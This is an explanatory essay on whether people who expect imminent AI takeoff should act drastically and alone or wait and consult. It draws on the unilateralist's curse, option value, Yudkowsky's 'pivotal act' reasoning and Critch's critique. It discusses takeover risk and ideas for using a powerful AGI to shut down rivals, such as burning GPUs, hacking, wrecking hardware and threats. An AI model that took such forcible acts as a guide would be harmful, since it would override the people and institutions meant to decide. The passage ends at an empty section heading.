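# The option value of waiting when AI takeoff is believed to be imminent

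## The argument for acting before it is too late, and the ideas behind it

Some people who work on artificial intelligence expect that AI systems will soon go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, a transition called takeoff. Someone who expects this may also believe that a drastic step taken beforehand, such as halting a project, crippling a rival's or publishing a secret, would make a catastrophe less likely, and that the step will be impossible or pointless once takeoff is under way. They may then reason that whoever can take the step should take it now and alone, because consulting other people takes time.

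The usual advice to someone who believes takeoff is imminent is to wait, for two reasons. The first is the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people could each take the same step and the one most in favor of it ends up deciding for all of them. The second is what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Those who argue for acting at once try to show that neither reason holds when a sudden takeoff is expected soon.

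### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the whole world gets cooler despite the other nineteen's decision. This can happen even if no nation is selfish or careless, because all twenty may want what is best for everyone and disagree about what that is.

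Their model is short. There are *N* actors, and the act has a true value *V\**, the same whoever performs it, which none of them knows. Each actor sees the true value plus a random error of their own, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the resulting estimate is above zero. Suppose the act is in fact harmful, so that *V\** is negative. An actor wrongly approves of it when the error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors (*F(x)* is the chance that an error is no bigger than *x*), this happens with probability 1 − *F*(−*V\**). The harm is avoided only if all *N* actors escape the mistake, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

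*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor goes wrong only when the error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues round up and describe as passing 50%. The chance is about 58% with five actors and about 97% with twenty, the number in the sulfate particle example.

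The highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows, even though each individual judges as well as before and the average estimate stays at −1. In this situation, the highest estimate determines the outcome. With five actors, it is on average about 1.16 above the true value of −1, which makes it slightly positive. Similarly, in an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win it and then regret the price.

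These errors rarely prevent a good act. If the true value is +1, the act fails to happen only when all five actors wrongly judge it harmful, which has about one chance in ten thousand. Nearly all the group's mistakes therefore come from doing too much. The bias reverses when a joint effort needs every member and any one of them can block it, as with a veto in the UN Security Council. A pause in AI development that works only if every leading company joins would face this reversed bias, because the company with the lowest opinion of the pause would decide whether it happened.

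The model treats actors' errors as independent, but in notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that real actors are likely to share information, so their errors are not independent. This matters for AI, where many of the people concerned read the same forecasts. If everyone made exactly the same error, five actors would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure would drop back from 58% to 16%. They could still all be wrong together, and consulting each other would not fix that. In the same notes, the three allow that where people lean towards pessimism, the curse might offset the lean, though they think such cases may be rare.

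The curse also applies only to people who take their own estimates at face value. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that many readers mistake it for a collective action problem that affects any group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues say that a sufficiently rational actor could correct for the curse without talking to anyone, and they list other remedies, such as voting and deferring to existing law. But the first remedy most people think of is to wait and hear others' views.

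A more hostile reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies on a concession in the 2016 paper that history does not clearly show the world would have been better off had mavericks and dissidents held back. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful lone acts may be better remembered than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. Neither suggestion settles the historical question, but the arithmetic behind the curse holds either way. If people have other reasons to act too seldom, the curse may happen to offset them. Whether the people now able to take drastic steps over AI are too timid or too bold is a separate empirical question.

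### What waiting is worth

The option value of waiting is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more, compared with committing now. Suppose a homeowner suspects that the old oak beside the house is rotten and is thinking of felling it, and a tree surgeon can inspect it next week. Felling the oak can't be undone, but the homeowner can still do it after the inspection. Waiting a week therefore has some value even if the homeowner thinks the tree probably has to go, because the surgeon's verdict might change the decision.

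The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes the same thing on a larger scale, with a choice between preserving a forest and clearing it for farmland. Waiting is valuable in this way only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn something in the meantime. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that companies face these conditions all the time, since a firm usually cannot get back the money it puts into a factory but can often put off building until it knows more about prices. Even a homeowner who cared only about the average result, and not at all about risk, would have the same reason to wait for the surgeon.

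The reason for waiting can fail in two ways. The tree surgeon may be unable to tell a sound oak from a rotten one, so waiting a week for the appointment gains nothing. Or a storm may bring the tree through the roof before the appointment. The OECD chapter raises the second difficulty with global warming. Money spent on cutting emissions may be lost for good if warming turns out to be mild, but warming that continues during the delay may be just as permanent. People who want to act at once on AI generally claim something like both, that no expert can settle the question in time and that the danger is nearly here.

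### Soon and sudden

Whether superintelligence is near depends on two things that discussions of AI often conflate: when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can) arrives, and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. The second is the classic definition of takeoff speed, which Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* traces to a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. Both endpoints are vague, so forecasters have looked for clearer milestones. Those in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) include the full automation of coding and AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

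Planned Obsolescence describes a fast view in which AI that can do all the work of AI research improves itself in an accelerating loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months. New physical technology that would have taken people centuries to develop then follows in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the loop also has to include making chips and machines, and the change takes years. Many people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, even if they think human-level AI is close.

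How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses "timelines" for when advanced AI arrives and "takeoff speeds" for what happens after that. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another LessWrong post, objects that people hear "slow" as "later", when a smooth takeoff might well bring superintelligence earlier because AI would have been helping to build better AI all along. A commenter on the post points out that someone in 2000 could have predicted a takeoff that was both distant and sudden, with superintelligence arriving before 2029 and only a short step up from the first transformative systems. Another point from the discussion is that progress can be smooth and still be hard to predict.

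Whether there is time to consult others depends on how long takeoff lasts as well as how soon it starts. If takeoff is near but will take five years, there may be time to talk while it is happening. If it will take a week but is twenty years away, there is time to talk now and to build institutions that can decide quickly later. Even if takeoff is both near and sudden, one could still wait if a clear sign would come first, by preparing to act and holding off until the sign appeared. The decision is hard when takeoff is near, sudden and poorly signalled.

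### The argument in five premises

Here, *the act* means the large, hard-to-reverse step, and *the window* means the period in which that step is possible and can still make a difference. The argument runs as follows.

1. Takeoff may begin within the time that consulting others would take.
2. Once takeoff has begun, the act will be impossible or useless.
3. Failing to act would be disastrous.
4. Waiting will teach the actor nothing decisive.
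5. The actor expects the act to help.

The conclusion is that the actor should act now, without waiting for others.

The word "may" in premise 1 covers almost any probability, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that the window closes within a month is a much weaker reason for haste than an even chance. The length of the consultation matters as much as the date of takeoff. A phone call to three colleagues takes an afternoon and a treaty takes years, so an actor who has no time for the treaty may still have time for the call.

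The claim that failing to act would be disastrous can mean that disaster follows if *nobody* acts, or that it follows if *this* actor does not. The first can be true without the second in the setting of the unilateralist's curse, because several people can do the same thing. If the act is truly good, with a value of +1 in the model, and four others judge it independently, the chance that all four hold back is less than one in a thousand. One person's restraint then does very little harm, but it does a great deal if the others cannot act or if each of them is waiting for somebody else.

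Premise 4, that waiting will teach nothing decisive, is a stronger claim than it seems. Another month presumably will not reveal whether superintelligence can be made safe, but it would let the actor learn what other well-informed people think. The premise therefore implies that none of their opinions, whatever they turned out to be, could rightly change the actor's mind. The expectation that the act will help then rests only on the actor's own estimate, and the person most eager to act is the one whose estimate is most likely to be too high.

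The five premises leave open which act to take, and people have used this kind of urgency to argue for opposing acts. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), staff at AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown before an "intelligence explosion", while companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that failing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a halt to AI development but announced steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, highlighted a passage describing a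 delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The forecaster Eli Lifland goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume only if talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to hold China back. The most extreme option is what AI safety writers call a pivotal act, a single step by one actor that is large enough to move the world off a path to catastrophe.

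These writers need not all accept all five premises, and some of the acts fit the premises better than others. A company can end a six-week delay whenever it likes, though it may not regain the lead it gave up, whereas nobody can take back a leak. The window for acting closes when a rival gets there first for a company that races, and when takeoff begins for one that wants a pause. Two people could therefore both find the argument convincing and undo each other's work, a tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues warn can arise between actors who disagree.

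One of the historical cases in their paper involves this kind of urgency. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to the paper started the British bomb project. He later believed he had overestimated the German threat.

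Yet the model does not include time. The act has the same value today as next month, and each actor either performs it or does not. Actors cannot choose to delay, so the model assigns no loss to delay. Bostrom and colleagues remark that communication is often "costly and time-consuming", and they look for remedies that need less of it, but their formula leaves this out. The OECD's forest example includes time but has only one owner. Even someone who accepts both calculations cannot use either to decide whether to spend a week consulting the other people who could act, when there is a one-in-ten chance that the opportunity to act will pass before the week is out.

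## The case that waiting gives up the only chance to act

The fullest defence of refusing to spend that week consulting is in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has argued that no clear sign will come in time, and that the first actor able to stop the others has a limited period to do so. He also thinks that most of the people one might consult have never faced the problem. Activists and other writers have added arguments from law, probability and history.

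### No agreed signal

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw people who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it empties buildings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

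He expects warning signs before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, but no clear alarm. People can explain away any impressive result by saying that the task turned out to be easier than they thought, which was a fair comment when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. We can't rely on experts to see AGI coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the year Rotblat began to worry about a uranium bomb, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Wright and Fermi knew more about their fields than almost anyone, and people further from the work had even less warning.

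A commenter under the essay compares the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls remaining is twenty. If AGI depends on insights that have the same small chance of arriving each year, then the estimated date never gets closer, and it is useless to wait until it does.

Yudkowsky also doubts that institutions would respond well to a later sign. If they dismiss a danger thirty years away, he sees no reason to expect them to handle it competently when it is five years away. Similarly, he noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when the year was up. Nine years later, after many startling AI results, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving expressed the same worry in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions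 Until It's Too Late* (2026). Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

All this suggests that waiting will teach the actor little about when takeoff will come, though the actor might still learn that the planned step would do harm. In Yudkowsky's account, the students in the smoky room watched each other's faces but did not ask one another what they thought, so the experiment is a better reason to distrust a calm-looking crowd than to ignore a colleague's considered opinion.

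Yudkowsky wanted people to start AI safety research early. He suggested that anyone inclined to put it off should spend a couple of hours every six months working out the best plan they could, and then publish it. If AGI turns out to be far away, they will have lost an afternoon or two. His essay does not show that people should be as quick to sabotage a data centre.

### The first actor able to stop the others

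In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) comes closer to defending a drastic act. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest companies all hold back, weaker ones eventually catch up, so restraint only delays the deadline. Building an AI too weak to hurt anyone doesn't help either, because it won't stop the next developer. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one.

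His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. A much weaker action would leave some rival free to carry on, but a strong enough one requires an AI that could kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong. They would have to get those goals right on the first serious try.

Yudkowsky thinks that every known pivotal act lies outside the range of respectable discussion, and he expects that to continue. An actor who accepted this might not consult others, because asking for permission would bring a refusal whatever the act's merits and might also alert the rivals it was meant to stop.

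Yet Yudkowsky's own figures leave some time to wait. He repeatedly says a rival could destroy the world six months, a year or two years after the leader could have. A three-week consultation fits into six months, unless takeoff is so sudden that the first AGI gets out of control within days. His argument is also about an actor who already has a powerful AI that does what its makers intend, which he thinks nobody is on course to have. An employee with a secret to leak is in a different position. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, people cannot solve the problem with the means they have today, so the leak would not be a pivotal act.

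In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) prefers to spread such a change over many institutions, because a lab that planned it alone would frighten its rivals. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what violence the shared version would inflict on countries that refused to join. But he has since endorsed a collective remedy as a co-author of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Governments would have to carry out that response, and they take time to act.

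### Whether the others have studied the matter

Even if there is time to ask experts, Yudkowsky would doubt their answers. In the fire-alarm essay, he describes a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60% on these puzzles, and within a few months one scored about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on any model of progress.

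Yudkowsky found more evidence in a 2017 survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a date 121 years away. Others, who were asked about every *task*, gave a date 44 years away. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they were making up answers. Commenters suggested a kinder explanation, that the first group had just estimated when individual jobs would be automated and felt obliged to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

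*AGI Ruin* is harsher and criticizes the AI safety field itself. Yudkowsky writes that most of its researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field could not recognize real progress if it happened. He also complains of people too "modest" to trust their own judgment when they see gaping holes in what serious-looking people believe. If he is right, much of what an actor learns by consulting the field will be unreliable.

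Other people's noisier estimates still deserve some weight, though, and the model behind the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how much. The standard way to pool independent estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose four other people have errors three times as large as the actor's. Each then gets a ninth of the actor's weight, and together they have four-thirteenths of the total, or about 31%, which is enough to tip a close decision. For their combined share to fall below 4%, their errors would have to be ten times as large as the actor's. If all four make the same mistakes because they read the same things, they count as one person, with a share of 10% when their errors are three times the actor's. To disregard the others, the actor therefore has to be much better informed than they are, or very sure of the answer, and people who have misjudged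 an act may well believe they are both.

Some people who have studied the question disagree with Yudkowsky. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, long expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. A commenter on *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026* judges that Christiano's predictions have done somewhat better, although Christiano apparently lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and reports that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. The same commenter thinks that hardly anyone else who argued with Yudkowsky predicted as well. That may be a fair point in Yudkowsky's favor, since it leaves few people worth calling, but it also means that calling them would not take long.

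### The defence of necessity

The activist group Stop AI planned to make a version of this argument in court. It announced that its members would peacefully blockade the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office on October 21, 2024, and return after each arrest until the authorities kept them in custody. At their trial they would plead necessity, a defence that can excuse a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists have tried this defence with mixed results.

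The necessity plea needs much the same premises as the argument for acting at once. The harm must be close and serious, and the defendant must have had good reason to think that the act would help. Courts commonly also ask whether there was a lawful alternative, which roughly means whether there was time to act another way. In its press release, Stop AI put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99% and mentioned experts who thought AGI could arrive that year. But the organizer who explained the plan online thought that AGI within a year made no sense, and based the plea partly on harm the group believed OpenAI was already doing. A court might find that argument easier to accept, but it does not depend on takeoff being near.

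The group also cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, so its members could claim to act for a majority, though the organizer admitted that most of that majority probably did not feel strongly yet. A sit-in is also a mild unilateral act. It ends when the police remove the protesters, and a judge or jury then decides whether they were right. Someone who destroyed a rival's chips could also face a jury, but the verdict could not undo the damage.

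### Acting as if takeoff is near

The arguments so far give reasons to think that there is little time to act. The argument from leverage applies even to someone who thinks there is probably plenty. If takeoff is decades away, a person who acts now has wasted a little effort and can try again. If takeoff is near, only what people do now will count. Someone who doesn't know which is true risks little by acting early and a great deal by waiting, so they should act as if takeoff is near.

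The argument looks very strong when put in numbers. Suppose acting now gains 100 if takeoff is near and loses 1 if it is far off. With only a 10% chance that takeoff is near, the expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 0.9. Acting would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1%.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the idea that early action counts for so much more. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It grants that fewer people are preparing for the earliest scenario and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher in it, but later dates leave time for money, researchers and understanding to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which does and funds much of this work, has grown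 by 10 to 25% a year. At 15%, resources would triple in eight years.

Forethought also asks how good the world would be if it escaped an AI takeover, since avoiding takeover is worth more if what follows is good. Two of its researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of a near-best future by multiplying the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of giving power to people with good enough values, and of those people not going astray later. Mia got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while Will got 0.044 and 0.068. On Mia's figures, it makes sense to concentrate on 2027 only if one can reduce the takeover risk by at least 29% more for 2027 than for 2035, and on Will's figures by at least 54% more.

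Forethought thinks that well-informed people who can start useful work immediately probably clear this bar, and that funders probably don't, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. The figures are very rough. Mia's estimate for 2027 is nearly five times Will's, and both say they could have ranked the short timeline highest on a different day. But their work shows that the claim "only what people do now will count" needs an argument, even for someone who is sure that takeoff would be dangerous.

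Forethought compares ways of using effort and money, where a mistake usually just wastes them. The simple version of the leverage argument leaves out two larger risks of a drastic act. If takeoff is slow, an act of sabotage sets the company and its government against the people who warned of the danger, and it may use up an option that would have been worth more later. If takeoff is fast, the act may fail or provoke the race it was supposed to prevent.

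Suppose that when takeoff is near, the act has a 20% chance of achieving the full 100 and otherwise does damage of 10. Its expected value is then 20 − 8 = 12. Suppose also that it does damage of 20 when takeoff is far off. At a 10% chance of near takeoff, the expected gain is 1.2 and the expected loss is 18. The actor would need to be more than 62% sure that takeoff is near, whereas 1% was enough before. The numbers are invented, and a different act would have different ones. But the leverage argument relies on the claim that acting early has almost no downside, which is true of reading, planning and research far more often than of the acts in dispute.

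### The record of people who acted alone

Defenders of acting alone can also appeal to history, which Bostrom and colleagues concede does not clearly favor conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the 2013 version of their paper said a rule of conformity might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version dropped this example. The later version kept the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The post adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman.

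The post's explanation is that people already have plenty of reasons to hold back. They like to agree with the people around them and stay loyal to their friends, and societies have punished dissenters in ways ranging from denying them promotions to executing them. Another rule favoring deference would only slow progress further. The author thinks that anyone who opposes a particular act should say what harm it would do, but accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for special caution.

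These are good examples of courage, but most are poor tests of the curse. One commenter points out that the model assumes shared aims, whereas Galileo and the Church had different values, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Other commenters argue that technology has made lone acts harder to reverse.

The examples also provide little evidence about acting before a chance disappears. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try for a month and then give up. Ellsberg's leak was irreversible, but he spent many months trying to interest members of Congress before he went to the newspapers. Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, did have only minutes. But he used his own authority to avoid setting off something that nobody could have taken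 back, so an advocate of waiting could cite him too.

### The same argument for building it now

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post from late November 2026, argues against a pause on the grounds that the chance to build superintelligence might not return. It holds that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, the post argues, it would be hard to restart, and the pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up. The post concludes that now may be the best opportunity there will ever be.

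In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would also think it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they want it to take the time to do the job properly. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable.

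People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about this kind of reasoning. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that safety-minded companies should stop on their own whatever their rivals do. If there is no global pause, he thinks the best remaining plan is for such companies to use a lead of perhaps two or six months for safety research, with help from AI systems just short of superintelligence. A company that has already stopped will have no lead to use. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can pause, have its staff work on alignment in the meantime, and resume training if others don't follow.

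Fear of losing the only chance can support such different policies without the argument being invalid. People with different beliefs about the facts can reason in the same way and reach opposite conclusions, and one of them may be right. But a feeling of urgency is not evidence for any particular act, because others feel just as much urgency about the opposite step, and at least one side is mistaken.

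People may be able to restart AI development if a pause turns out to be a mistake, but they will not get another try if they build a superintelligence that turns out to be hostile. The usual argument for keeping options open therefore favors a pause, provided that the pause can be undone. wolajacy denies that it can, while Grace thinks it very likely can, and much of their dispute depends on whether investors who had pulled out of AI would come back.

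## The case that those who act first overrate the cost of waiting

People who fear losing their only chance to act rely on an estimate of how much time is left and a judgment about what to do with it. Both are subject to the unilateralist's curse. When several people could each take the same action, the first to take it tends to be someone who thinks more highly of it and expects less time than most of the others do, and that person is probably wrong about both.

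### The shortest estimate

A hypothetical example shows how large the error about timing can be. Suppose takeoff is five years away and people's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.7 in the natural logarithm, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between two and a half and ten years. Suppose also that nobody is biased towards early or late dates, and that each person's error is independent of everyone else's.

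| People making an estimate | Typical shortest estimate | Chance that someone says less than a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 years | 5% |
| 10 | 1.7 years | 10% |
| 100 | 0.9 years | 66% |

As with estimates of the act's value, the most extreme estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. People may also share errors. If relying on the same data tripled everyone's estimate of the time until takeoff, the shortest of ten estimates would typically be about right.

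The decision to consult others depends on the closing risk, the probability that the window closes while one waits. Suppose each person treats their estimate as the average time until takeoff and thinks takeoff is equally likely to begin in any month. Someone who expected takeoff in five years would put the closing risk of a month's consultation at 1.7%. The person with the shortest of the 100 estimates would put it at about 9%, which is five times too high. Even by that person's estimate, the chance that the window stays open through the month is more than 90%.

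Wrongly believing that time is short makes misjudging an act more dangerous, because people who think they have no time don't consult others who could correct them. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, if five people each judge a harmful act for themselves, there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. Suppose that anyone who approves of the act but thinks there is time consults the others first, and the others talk them out of it. Then only people who approve of the act and also believe that less than two years remain still act alone. About one person in ten makes that mistake about time, and only 1.5% make both mistakes, so the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead falls to about 7%, though in a group of a hundred it is 78%.

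These figures assume that the two mistakes are unrelated. If people who expect takeoff too soon also tend to overrate drastic remedies, as seems likely, more people will make both mistakes. In the extreme case, where everyone who thinks less than two years remain also approves of the act, the chance for five people rises from 7% to 39%. An actor could correct for all this privately by demanding a stronger case before acting, but people who feel they have no time to consult others may not take the time to do that either.

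### What other people's delay reveals

Someone who waits can also learn from what others do. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modeled this in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994). Some firms have an opportunity to invest, and investing is more profitable when more firms have that opportunity. No firm knows how many others have it, and each can learn this only by watching who invests. Each would like the others to go first, but delay reduces profits, so each invests immediately with the probability that makes investing now and waiting equally attractive. If many invest, the rest infer that prospects are good and follow. If none do, they conclude that prospects are poor and investment stops, even if it would have been profitable.

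The same reasoning applies to a drastic step over AI. If other people could have taken it last month and did not, their restraint is evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on why they held back. Suppose an act in the curse model is worth either +1 or −1, and an actor thinks the two equally likely. Four other people could also take it, and none has. If each of them would have acted as soon as they approved, the probability that the act is good falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If only a fifth of those who approve would have acted by now, because the rest are waiting for someone else to start, the probability falls only to 35%.

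The firms in Chamley and Gale's model can only watch each other, but people who want the same outcome can talk to each other. If the other four have held off, the actor would learn far more by talking to them than by watching for another month. The model therefore gives a reason to consult people, but only a weak reason to wait and watch.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) adds a deadline. In their model of a stock market bubble, traders discover one after another that shares are overpriced, but none of them knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts once enough traders have sold. Each trader wants to catch the last of the gains but sell before the crash, so they all keep their shares for a while after learning the truth. A trader would sell at once if they knew they were the last to find out, and would hold on for longer if they knew they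 were the first.

A person who has just become alarmed about takeoff is similarly unsure how many others noticed before them. They could just as easily be among the first, even if they assume they noticed at the last minute. If they are early, there is time, and other people will soon share their alarm and may be willing to act with them. If they are late, there is little time, but many others have known for a while and have decided against the act, or at least have not done it. The comparison is loose, because the traders make money by waiting and an alarmed person does not. Also, no single trader can burst the bubble, whereas the curse arises when one person can do the act alone.

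### When the shortest estimate comes from an insider

The shortest estimate may be the best one if it comes from someone with more information, such as an engineer who has seen test results from an unreleased model. Others may give longer estimates only because they haven't seen those results. In that case, treating the shortest estimate as random error would discard the most useful information in the group.

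Outsiders can't easily tell an insider from a pessimist. Suppose that one person in a hundred knows the true date of takeoff, that there is a 10% chance it is less than a year away, and that the other 99 estimate as before, centred on five years. On average, about one of those 99 will say "less than a year" by mistake, whatever the true date. Someone who hears a stranger say it should therefore think the stranger more than ten times as likely to be mistaken as to be the insider.

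The engineer, however, can reasonably rely on the test results. The reply works for people whose estimate rests on evidence that others lack, but not for someone who has read the same forecasts as everyone else and finds them more frightening. Suppose an actor sees a one-in-ten chance that the window will close within a week, which implies an average wait of about nine weeks. If takeoff were really five years away, ordinary scatter would produce an estimate that short in about one person in a million. Anyone this alarmed who can't point to something specific that they know and others don't has probably made a mistake.

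Insiders are also subject to selection, though less severely. If twenty engineers had seen the results and their estimates scattered with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the shortest would typically be 3.4 years when the truth was five. The shortest estimate from twenty outsiders would be about 1.4 years. An insider who is more worried than all their equally informed colleagues should still wonder why, and can quickly ask them, since they work in the same building and already know the results.

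Knowing more about when takeoff will happen also does not make someone a better judge of what acting would do. Test results might show that a model can do AI research by itself, but not whether publishing this fact would bring in regulators or prompt rivals to copy the method. An engineer could be right that takeoff is six months away and still do harm by leaking. The people best informed about the effects of a leak may be lawyers, diplomats or people who have worked for the rivals.

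### How readiness to act shortens the window

The time left also depends partly on how people plan to use it. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) explains why, discussing organizations that intend to build AGI safely and then use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Such an organization might hack its competitors and destroy their data, wreck their hardware with tiny robots, flood the media with campaigns against them, or threaten them.

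Critch expects the plan to cause trouble long before anyone can carry it out. Neighbouring institutions will not want to work with people who take an adversarial view of everyone else. As the organization grows, its members will no longer all know one another, and a new colleague who questions the plan will look like a potential traitor. People will leave for other companies and tell others there about the plan. Rivals who hear of it will fear for their property, and perhaps for their physical safety, since an attack on their machines might go wrong and injure them. They will then race harder and take more risks to avoid being at the organization's mercy.

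The organization would see its rivals speeding up and could easily take this as confirmation that there was no time to lose. The window would indeed be closing faster, but partly because of the organization's own plan. Critch adds that if the organization obtained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

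All this is a prediction, and Critch offers no case in which it has happened. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI labs should shut down other labs, but he found that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the idea, so rivals had little to fear in 2022. The argument also applies better to organizations than to individuals, because an employee who secretly plans a leak frightens nobody beforehand. But if companies came to expect such leaks, they would probably share less with their staff, and employees would have fewer well-informed colleagues to consult.

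Critch also objects that the argument for a forcible shutdown does not follow from its premises. He shares Yudkowsky's fear that a rival would eventually build a dangerous AGI if nobody stopped it, but he argues that the first lab need not stop it alone. The lab will probably develop other startling capabilities on the way to AGI, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but he does not want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

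On this view, the months before takeoff can create options as well as use them up. A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts favor them because they doubt that global institutions would act even if they saw the evidence, not because of a logical mistake. Telling these supporters that a task is "the UN's job" doesn't help if nobody can get the UN to care. Another commenter took a middle view, citing Covid-19 as the kind of shock that can change officials' priorities without making them wiser. Someone who had already met the regulators, built the vaccine factories and designed the trials could have won approval much sooner. People who use a delay to prepare for such a shock gain more from it than people who just wait.

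### Hurrying to do something that would not work

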